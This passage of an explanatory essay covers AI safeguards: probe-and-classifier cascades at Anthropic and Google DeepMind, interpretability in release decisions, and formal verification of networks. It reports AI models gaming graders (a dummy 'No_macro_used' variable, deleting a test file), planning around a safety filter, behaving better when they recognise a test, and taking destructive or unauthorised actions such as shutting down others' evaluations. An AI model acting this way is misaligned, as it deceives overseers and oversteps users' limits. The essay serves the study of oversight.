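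Testers had found weaknesses that arose because one classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the question. Testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair.

To reduce the compute required, the team built a cascade. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger and more accurate one. The first stage could be wrong fairly often without causing refusals, since it only referred exchanges to the second. But because it processed every exchange, it still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute.

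The team then replaced the first stage with an activation probe. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the model uses to choose the next token and normally then discards. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function used earlier to train reward models. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. If w · a + b is −4, p is about 2%; if it is 2, p is about 88%.

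The model has already computed the activations that the probe reads, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

A single odd token can produce a high score, so the team trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. The team also focused training on the points where the probe's scores were highest, because a harmful exchange may begin innocently, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag the innocent part.

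In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores, before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. The classifier can thus offset a false alarm from the probe. The combination also caught more attacks than either part alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. Testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours.

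### How many harmless chats does it refuse?

Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, although the two rates measure different things.

The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations and amounts to about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic said at the time was not statistically significant. The 0.05% figure is the share of queries that the new system flagged during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It comes from a shadow deployment, which usually means the system scores traffic without acting on it. It also includes any correct flags, so the number of harmless chats refused would be somewhat lower than the estimate of 5,000.

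Cunningham and colleagues also give production figures for their own version of the old design and for each step towards the new one:

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Refusals per ten million production queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 3,800 |
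| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 3,600 |
| Probe followed by probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5,000 |

On this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, not by 87%, and the cascade without a probe refused the fewest queries. The probe's main benefit was lower cost. Its advantage in testing is less certain because it is based on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

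### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short requests failed badly on long ones, and Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks placed in long inputs, and a more elaborate one that learned how much weight to give each token missed 88%.

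Averaging a probe's scores across a long input can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose a harmful request occupies 200 tokens that score 5 each, and the other 99,800 tokens score −1 each. The average is about −0.99, so the input looks harmless. The redesigned probe takes a weighted average within a window of ten tokens, slides the window along the input and keeps the highest result, which here is 5. It missed about 3% of the attacks in long inputs, even though the team had trained it only on short ones. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

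Keeping the highest score gives a long input more chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The design the team selected flagged about 1%.

The team then paired its probe with a prompted classifier, which is an ordinary language model given instructions for judging requests. The system lets requests with low probe scores through, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to the language model. Anthropic's cascade instead escalates everything above a single threshold. The pair did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide.

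"Better" depends on how mistakes are weighted. The team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and it wanted almost never to block an ordinary user. As with Anthropic's thresholds, the safeguard was designed partly to avoid inconveniencing existing customers.

Google used these findings when it put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and that the probes they studied check only what users send, not what Gemini answers. OpenAI also has a two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a light filter that looks for dangerous topics and, when it finds one, triggers a classifier that uses more compute.

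### From research instrument to add-on

Probes began as a research instrument. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained them on the layers of finished neural networks to find out what information each layer contained. About ten years after that paper, two of the largest AI labs were using probes to screen their traffic. Anthropic says its production probes build on its interpretability research.

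Activation probes became a standard safeguard as an add-on that takes little extra compute. A production probe uses activations that the model already computes, leaves difficult cases to a conventional classifier, and doesn't give anyone a say over whether the model is released. A probe is slightly harder to separate from the model than a text classifier is, because it works only with the activations of the model it was trained on, so the lab must train another for the next model. But that training is quick and doesn't change the model.

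This history is consistent with the idea that labs adopt what fits their pipelines. It is also consistent with the rival explanation that labs adopt what demonstrably works, because the probes worked and the labs could verify this by counting how many known attacks the probes caught. A probe can pass that test without explaining anything about the model, so its success is weak evidence that interpretability is ready for harder tasks, such as showing what a model is disposed to do.

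The order of events somewhat supports the idea that convenience mattered separately from effectiveness. By early 2025, Anthropic's classifiers already stopped 95% of the attacks in its automated tests. Some of the following year's work made them harder to beat, but much of it went into reducing the computing power they needed. That requirement seems to have affected how widely Anthropic could use classifiers more than whether it used them.

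### One model, two products

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it generally until it had stronger safeguards. On 9 June it released a successor as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which was for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights.

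Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, and for work on building rival frontier models. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The cybersecurity safeguards combine a probe and a classifier as described above. Anthropic said at the launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the older model, and that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal to release Fable sooner. Mythos 5 came with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

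This is the clearest case of a separable safeguard, since the public product and the restricted one differ only in the software around the model. It also shows why a lab might want a classifier that annoys its customers. Without these classifiers, Anthropic would have been unwilling to sell the model to most of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

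Anthropic soon had to adjust them. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable returned on 1 July. In August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If these protections had existed only in the model's weights, each change would have required more post-training and another round of tests.

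Because the two products share their weights, the gap between their scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic published such a comparison for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September. The blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, because tasks unrelated to cybersecurity triggered its cybersecurity safeguards. This is an alignment tax like the one OpenAI measured in InstructGPT, except that Anthropic can remove it for chosen customers. The company kept the arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invited organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version.

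### Misuse and disposition

A classifier covers only the dangers its developers have named and trained it to recognise. Fable's classifiers are mostly aimed at people who would misuse the model, and they provide no evidence about what the model itself is disposed to do. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos because they are the same model underneath. Anthropic assesses the risk from the model's own conduct separately, and blocking more questions about biology would not lower its estimate of that risk. For the 5.1 models, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

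Separating these safeguards from the model also creates a weakness, because anyone who steals the weights gets the model without them. Anthropic concluded in its assessment of biological weapons risk that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

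## Why does interpretability inform release decisions but not decide them?

A classifier can stop a model from answering a dangerous question, but a lab also needs to know what the model will do when nobody is trying to misuse it. Labs usually find out by watching the model in test situations, which works badly if the model can tell that it is being tested. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative because the experiment took a couple of days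 and used a single task.

Interpretability offers a way around this problem by letting researchers check a model's activations for signs that it has identified a situation as a test, or its own action as against the rules, even when its output mentions neither. Anthropic now does this routinely and publishes the results. But there is no clear public case of a lab delaying or cancelling a release because of interpretability findings. This is largely because nobody knows how often these tools are wrong, which makes it hard for a lab to commit in advance to act on their results.

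### What a release gate would need

To build a release gate, a lab would first have to state the property it wants, for example that the model does not deceive its users to finish a task. It would need a detector that scores the model's activations for that property, and a threshold for passing. It would also have to know how often the detector passes models that lack the property and fails models that have it. Finally, the people who decide on releases would have to agree, before seeing the result, to follow it.

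The error rates matter more than one might expect, because seriously misaligned models are presumably rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of the models a lab is ready to release are misaligned, and that the detector flags 90% of the misaligned ones and 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 18 | 2 | 20 |
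| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged model really is misaligned is therefore

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.155

or about 15%. The gate stops about five sound models for each bad one.

Blocking every flagged model is still better on average than releasing it if releasing a misaligned model would do more than 5.4 times as much harm as holding back a sound one. That condition is easy to meet if a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe and a flag only delays release for a few weeks of further study. It is harder to meet if a flag means abandoning a model that took months to train. A pass is also informative, because it lowers the chance of misalignment from 2% to about 0.2%. Even a mediocre detector is therefore worth including in an assessment, as long as the lab knows its error rates.

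It is hard to find out whether the detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. In this example, a flag would be right at least half the time only if the rate were below about 1.8%. To show that with 95% confidence, a lab would have to run the detector on roughly 160 sound models without a single false alarm. No lab has 160 independent frontier models, let alone 160 that it knows to be sound.

### Anthropic's changing ambitions

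Anthropic has said more than its main rivals about using interpretability in this way. When it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it had not yet written the measures for AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), a category for models considerably more dangerous than any it then had. It said those measures might depend on solving open research problems, such as how to use interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. In November 2024, Anthropic researchers sketched three arguments that a lab might make for the safety of a hypothetical ASL-4 model. One relied on searching the model's internal features for signs of deception or sabotage, and assumed research progress that nobody had yet made.

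Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, set a more ambitious goal in his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted a "brain scan" for models that would very likely reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI before and after treatment. Amodei thought such tests would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed models at ASL-4.

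He was less sure when a reliable "MRI for AI" would arrive. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, but he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 because he feared that very powerful AI might arrive by then. He opposed mandating such scans at that stage because it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do. He preferred that governments make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

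By 2026 Anthropic had turned the idea into a more modest goal. That February it began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety projects with deadlines. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic planned to carry out, by 1 October, systematic alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave. The assessments would include interpretability findings, and staff would check their methods on models they had deliberately made misaligned.

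On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become "an important part" of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. Staff had also tested their arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. The company then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

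This may mean less than it seems, because the same goal also covered keeping Claude's constitution up to date and checking training data against it. Anthropic had stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that its other reviews had missed. The company had also largely kept its promise on interpretability, but that promise had shrunk since 2023. Anthropic had once suggested that interpretability might have to show that a dangerous model was safe, whereas the 2026 goal required only that staff include interpretability findings in an assessment. Neither version of the roadmap listed a finding that would hold back a release.

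Testing on deliberately misaligned models, the part that fell short, would have helped establish an error rate. Another goal in the same update was to build an automated system that could attack Anthropic's safeguards better than the people who did so for rewards. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 contests, and Anthropic declared the goal complete more than two months early. Staff could tell when they had succeeded because an attack on a classifier either gets through or doesn't, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a scan for deception has missed something.

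### What researchers found inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it limited to selected partners in April 2026, describes the most extensive use of these methods to that date. Researchers relied heavily on sparse autoencoders and activation verbalisers. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as "security bypass". An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary words. Its descriptions can include false details, so the researchers trusted a description more when the same idea recurred across many tokens.

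During post-training, Anthropic used the features to automatically flag the model's attempts at training tasks in which a feature linked to deception, unsafe behaviour or similar concerns was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set. A pipeline built on Claude sorted these attempts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the worst of the rest.

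In one attempt, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated as the model searched the computer for files revealing how its work would be graded. In another, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and added a variable, No_macro_used, that was set to "True" and did nothing. The verbaliser described this as an attempt to trick whatever program was checking the work, although the model had written nothing about being graded.

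A third case exposed a fault in the training. Anthropic asked the model to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. Emptying them was a valid solution, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented internally as moral ones. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected training problems that the search revealed.

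So interpretability changed the model, but at an earlier stage than release. The search couldn't have been used to decide whether to release the model anyway, because a rule that flags whatever exceeds the 99th percentile helps staff find what to examine but doesn't set a limit on acceptable deception.

The researchers also used interpretability to check their behavioural tests. They found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main test suite. They then suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested in an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model became more likely to help people misuse it, but it stayed below the level of two older, unmodified Claude models. This gave Anthropic some reason to believe its behavioural results.

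Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of its hacking ability, which staff could see from its performance, and not because of any of the above.

### The 24-hour hold

Alignment testing did briefly delay some internal use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. This time the company worried that a misaligned model might do damage inside its own systems. It kept the first usable version out of tools such as Claude Code, where models act on a computer with some independence, for 24 hours while a small group tested it.

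People from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They repeated the automated behavioural tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and jointly recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

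The hold missed the worst behaviour, which appeared in later internal use. One early version published an employee's technical material on a public website against the employee's wishes. Another, asked to stop a single evaluation, shut down similar ones belonging to everyone else. Anthropic had been most concerned about long sessions of independent work, but its automated tester could not imitate them well, and a small group of people couldn't reproduce the variety of real use. The worst actions were also rare, so finding them would have taken many more transcripts. Interpretability was little help because researchers read activations while a model is doing something, and testing had not yet led the model to do these things.

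The 24-hour hold is still the closest thing to an interpretability gate in Anthropic's published record. People had the authority to stop the model from going further, and interpretability researchers contributed to the recommendation. But their work was one part of a mostly behavioural exercise, which Anthropic described as a coarse check for the most acute risks. The hold also governed only internal use, where it meant a day's delay and no customer was waiting. Anthropic plans to repeat the exercise for later models and rehearse it on earlier versions.

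### Later models in 2026

Claude Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April, nine days after the Mythos Preview card. When researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, its deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than that of any earlier generation. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning and released the model. This is the clearest example of an interpretability finding that raised concern and informed a release without stopping it. If the finding had been subject to a release gate, Anthropic would have had to decide beforehand how large a rise would block the release.

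In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions crossed a line. In the September system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic put its analyses of model internals in a chapter on the reliability of its alignment assessment. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk for those models because of incidents that people could observe without examining the models' internals.

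The card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, looked more like a gate because it specified a property, a detector and a threshold, at least for a single transcript. Another AI system with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the automated tests, and a judge model scored several internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness meant that the tested model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

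But the 43% doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises this omission. A model that recognises every test would be acceptable if it behaved the same way regardless, but one that recognises a few tests and behaves well only in those would not be. Without an estimate of the effect, nobody can say what percentage should stop a release.

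### Checking the detector

To measure how many misaligned models a detector misses, researchers need models they know to be misaligned. They can make these deliberately, and call them model organisms. Amodei's essay describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help an investigator, but it doesn't give an error rate. A planted fault may also look different inside the network from one that develops unnoticed in ordinary training.

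Even a feature with a clear name can be hard to interpret. In Mythos Preview, researchers varied the strength of features related to breaking rules. Strengthening such a feature made a destructive action more likely in some contexts, but in others it made the model identify the action as a violation and stop. A strong reading could therefore mean that the model is about to misbehave or that it is about to refuse.

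The tools also gave conflicting results. When a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a way around the filter, and features for secrecy and policy violation became active. The verbaliser's output, however, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. In another case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser's output showed reasoning about the grader on about 10% of the tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed no sign of it. Anthropic's researchers leaned towards trusting the verbaliser and suspected that their autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. They may well have been right, but a release gate can't depend on researchers deciding afterwards which tool to trust.

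A second test could, in principle, make the evidence from a weak one much stronger. If a second detector had the same error rates as the one in the earlier example and made its mistakes independently, a model that failed both would be misaligned about 62% of the time instead of 15%. Independence is doubtful here, because the verbaliser for Mythos Preview was trained from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and Claude helped sort the suspicious transcripts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later assessment, argues that when most of the evaluators come from one family of models, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

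Making interpretability results a condition of release could also make the detector less reliable. A lab whose model fails the check will want to retrain it and try again. If the lab repeats this until the detector no longer flags the model, the fault may remain without the sign that used to reveal it. Anthropic says it never used feature activations directly as a training signal for Mythos Preview. That restraint is easier to maintain while the results are advisory, because no launch depends on a better score.

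### Doubts at Google DeepMind and new work on neurons

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became sceptical of sparse autoencoders after trying them on a practical problem. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders' features helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, especially in kinds of request absent from the training data. Simple probes on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on these unfamiliar requests. A probe using only one autoencoder feature failed to fit even the training examples. Probes combining about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

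The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later in 2025 it argued for judging interpretability by whether it solves concrete problems. The probes that now screen requests to Gemini fit that approach. Also in 2025, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a "misaligned persona" feature in models that had started to misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad answers. They suggested that developers could use such features as an early warning. Neither company has announced that such a result can block a release.

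Anthropic may still have been right to keep using sparse autoencoders despite the Google DeepMind result. The Google DeepMind team had labelled examples of what it was looking for, and a simple probe is hard to beat when those are available. Anthropic was often searching for problems it had not anticipated, and a large catalogue of features can suggest where to look. The result is discouraging for a release gate, however, because a lab would need its detector to work on a new model in unfamiliar situations, where the autoencoder features did worst.

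Another difficulty is that researchers may have found only a small fraction of a model's concepts. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had identified about 3% at most, so finding no feature for treachery would have been only weak evidence that the model had none.

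Late in 2026, two pieces of research challenged that belief. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable. He estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if researchers consider each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reached a compatible conclusion, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If this holds for the largest models, researchers could examine a model's neurons directly and depend less on a second network that may have missed something. They would still have to show that some pattern among those neurons reliably distinguishes a deceptive model from an honest one.

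### Would a better detector get a veto?

Poor tools may not be the whole explanation, because labs also rely on judgement where their tests are better established. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic's decisions about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are ultimately "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. On biological weapons, he asks the company to say what higher score would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic has conceded something similar about its threshold for models that can automate AI research. In February 2026, it said that ruling out this threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 had required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

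An interpretability gate would therefore have to meet a standard that many existing tests don't meet either. This makes it less likely that labs are singling interpretability out, and more likely that they are reluctant to make any test of a model's character or abilities binding on the people in charge. It also means that a detector with a known error rate would not become binding automatically, because someone at the lab would still have to give up the right to release a model that failed it.

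## Why is formal verification not used to approve frontier models?

An interpretability gate would depend on a detector with unknown error rates. A formal proof doesn't have that weakness, because proving that a network behaves a certain way for every input in some range rules out exceptions, even among inputs no tester thought to try.

No lab requires formal verification before releasing a frontier model, and none could at present. Existing tools can't handle networks that large, and nobody has stated in mathematical terms what a general-purpose chatbot must never do. AI has recently made proofs much easier to write, but so far this has helped more with ordinary software than with either of those problems.

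### A proof about a very small network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model's output has a given property for every input in a permitted set. It usually searches for a counterexample, which is a permitted input whose output lacks the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If it establishes that none exists, it has proved the property.

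The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. Consider a network with one input, x, one hidden unit, h, and one output, y:

h = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = 3h − 1

ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, then 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. That whole range is positive, so ReLU changes nothing and its output h has the same range. Multiplying h by 3 and subtracting 1 puts y between 1.4 and 2.6. If the rule is that y must stay below 3, this calculation proves that the rule holds for all of the infinitely many values x can take, which testing a million of them would not do.

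The bounds are exact here, but they are often too wide. Suppose another network has two identical units that each pass on x unchanged, and it subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero. But the method records only that each unit's value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, not that the two values are always equal. It therefore allows for one being at its lowest while the other is at its highest, and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. With that range, the method could not prove that the output stays below 0.1, even though it does.

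These errors grow from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some intermediate steps in a six-layer network, the final bounds differed by more than 700 from those of a more careful method. The careful method expresses each unit in terms of the original input, so identical units cancel, but it needs far more memory.

Another remedy is to split the problem into cases. If the verifier handles x from 0.9 to 1.0 separately from x from 1.0 to 1.1, the reported range for the subtraction shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1. It can also split on whether each ReLU receives a positive or a negative number. Splitting this way can eventually answer any such question about a ReLU network, but 30 undecided units can produce more than a billion combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow in the worst case.

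### How large a network can the tools handle?

Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier from a 2022 set of problems, has 138 million parameters, while GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many in 2020.

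Even that comparison overstates what verification can handle, because some of the problems for the large classifier let only a single pixel of the image change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The transformer problems use two image classifiers with fewer than 77,000 parameters each, and their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced a standard component to make them manageable to verify.

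The properties are narrow too:

| What the network does | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|
| Labels images | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | The advice obeys a rule throughout a range of flight conditions |
| Estimates the size of a database query's result | A larger input never gives a smaller estimate |
| Controls a simulated drone | The drone is stable throughout a region of starting states |
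| Predicts settings for a power grid | Any breach of the grid's physical limits stays within a tolerance |

Engineers can write each of these as inequalities between numbers. The contest problem closest to chatbot safety uses two small classifiers, one of which detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks that every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label. The people who proposed this problem suggest that verified classifiers could screen requests to larger systems. Such a classifier would fit a lab's pipeline as easily as the ones labs already use, but the proof covers only the box, and an attacker's wording may fall outside it.

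Making a network easier to verify can also make it worse at its job. For one set of problems, a researcher trained image classifiers to be easier to verify. When the guarantee covered changes of up to 2/255 of each pixel's range, one network labelled 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the label would hold for 66%. When the guarantee covered changes of up to 8/255, those figures fell to 57% and 35%, an alignment tax large enough that OpenAI's customers would have noticed it.

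So far, researchers have proved properties only of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. For very slight disturbances, its method certified just under half of the statements it checked about the second layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-word prediction 21% of the time, so even a better verifier could not have proved the model robust to synonyms.

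The number of possible prompts is another obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model might have to try every prompt. To avoid this, someone has to describe the permitted inputs by a rule the verifier can analyze, and ordinary conversation doesn't follow such a rule.

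Some researchers estimate the probability of harmful answers instead of trying to prove that a model is safe. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If 1,000 sampled answers are all harmless, a standard formula gives 99% confidence that the chance of harm is below about 0.53% for that prompt alone. The paper's method searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to them. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of harm, so it can show that a model is at least that dangerous but can't show that it is safe. A classifier or a person still has to decide which answers are harmful.

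### Guaranteed Safe AI

If nobody can prove much about a frontier model's network, it may be more practical to prove things about its proposed actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the AI system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a certificate that others can inspect. The AI can remain a black box because none of its proposed actions take effect without passing the check.

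One proposed example is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model would relate a molecule's structure to disease, the specification would rule out sequences useful for making pathogens, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from a given sequence was below a stated limit.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the world model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. A 1,000-step plan that provably meets the specification would then have at least a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of meeting it in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this dependence on a world model as a strength, since every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and theirs at least states them. Testing gives no comparable figure. They note that OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards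 within a day of release.

The main objection is that harm in the open world is hard to specify, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a detailed model of the user's life, because the same advice can help one person and injure another. A weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs, which interpretability researchers don't yet have. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable AI might satisfy the substitute and still do harm.

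The proponents reply that proof can start with narrow uses that have clear specifications. They suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted location. A self-driving car can have a precise rule against collisions even though nobody can define what it means to recognise a pedestrian. They also expect AI to help write specifications. They argue that the cost would fall over time because a lab could reuse its specifications and tools for each new model.

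This is a good argument for funding the work, and the narrow projects would be useful in themselves. But even a hundred proofs about particular uses wouldn't give a lab a way to approve a chatbot, because people buy general-purpose models for tasks that nobody specified in advance.

### What became of ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to put these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme first directed by David Dalrymple, the position paper's lead author. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's proposals before anyone acts on them.

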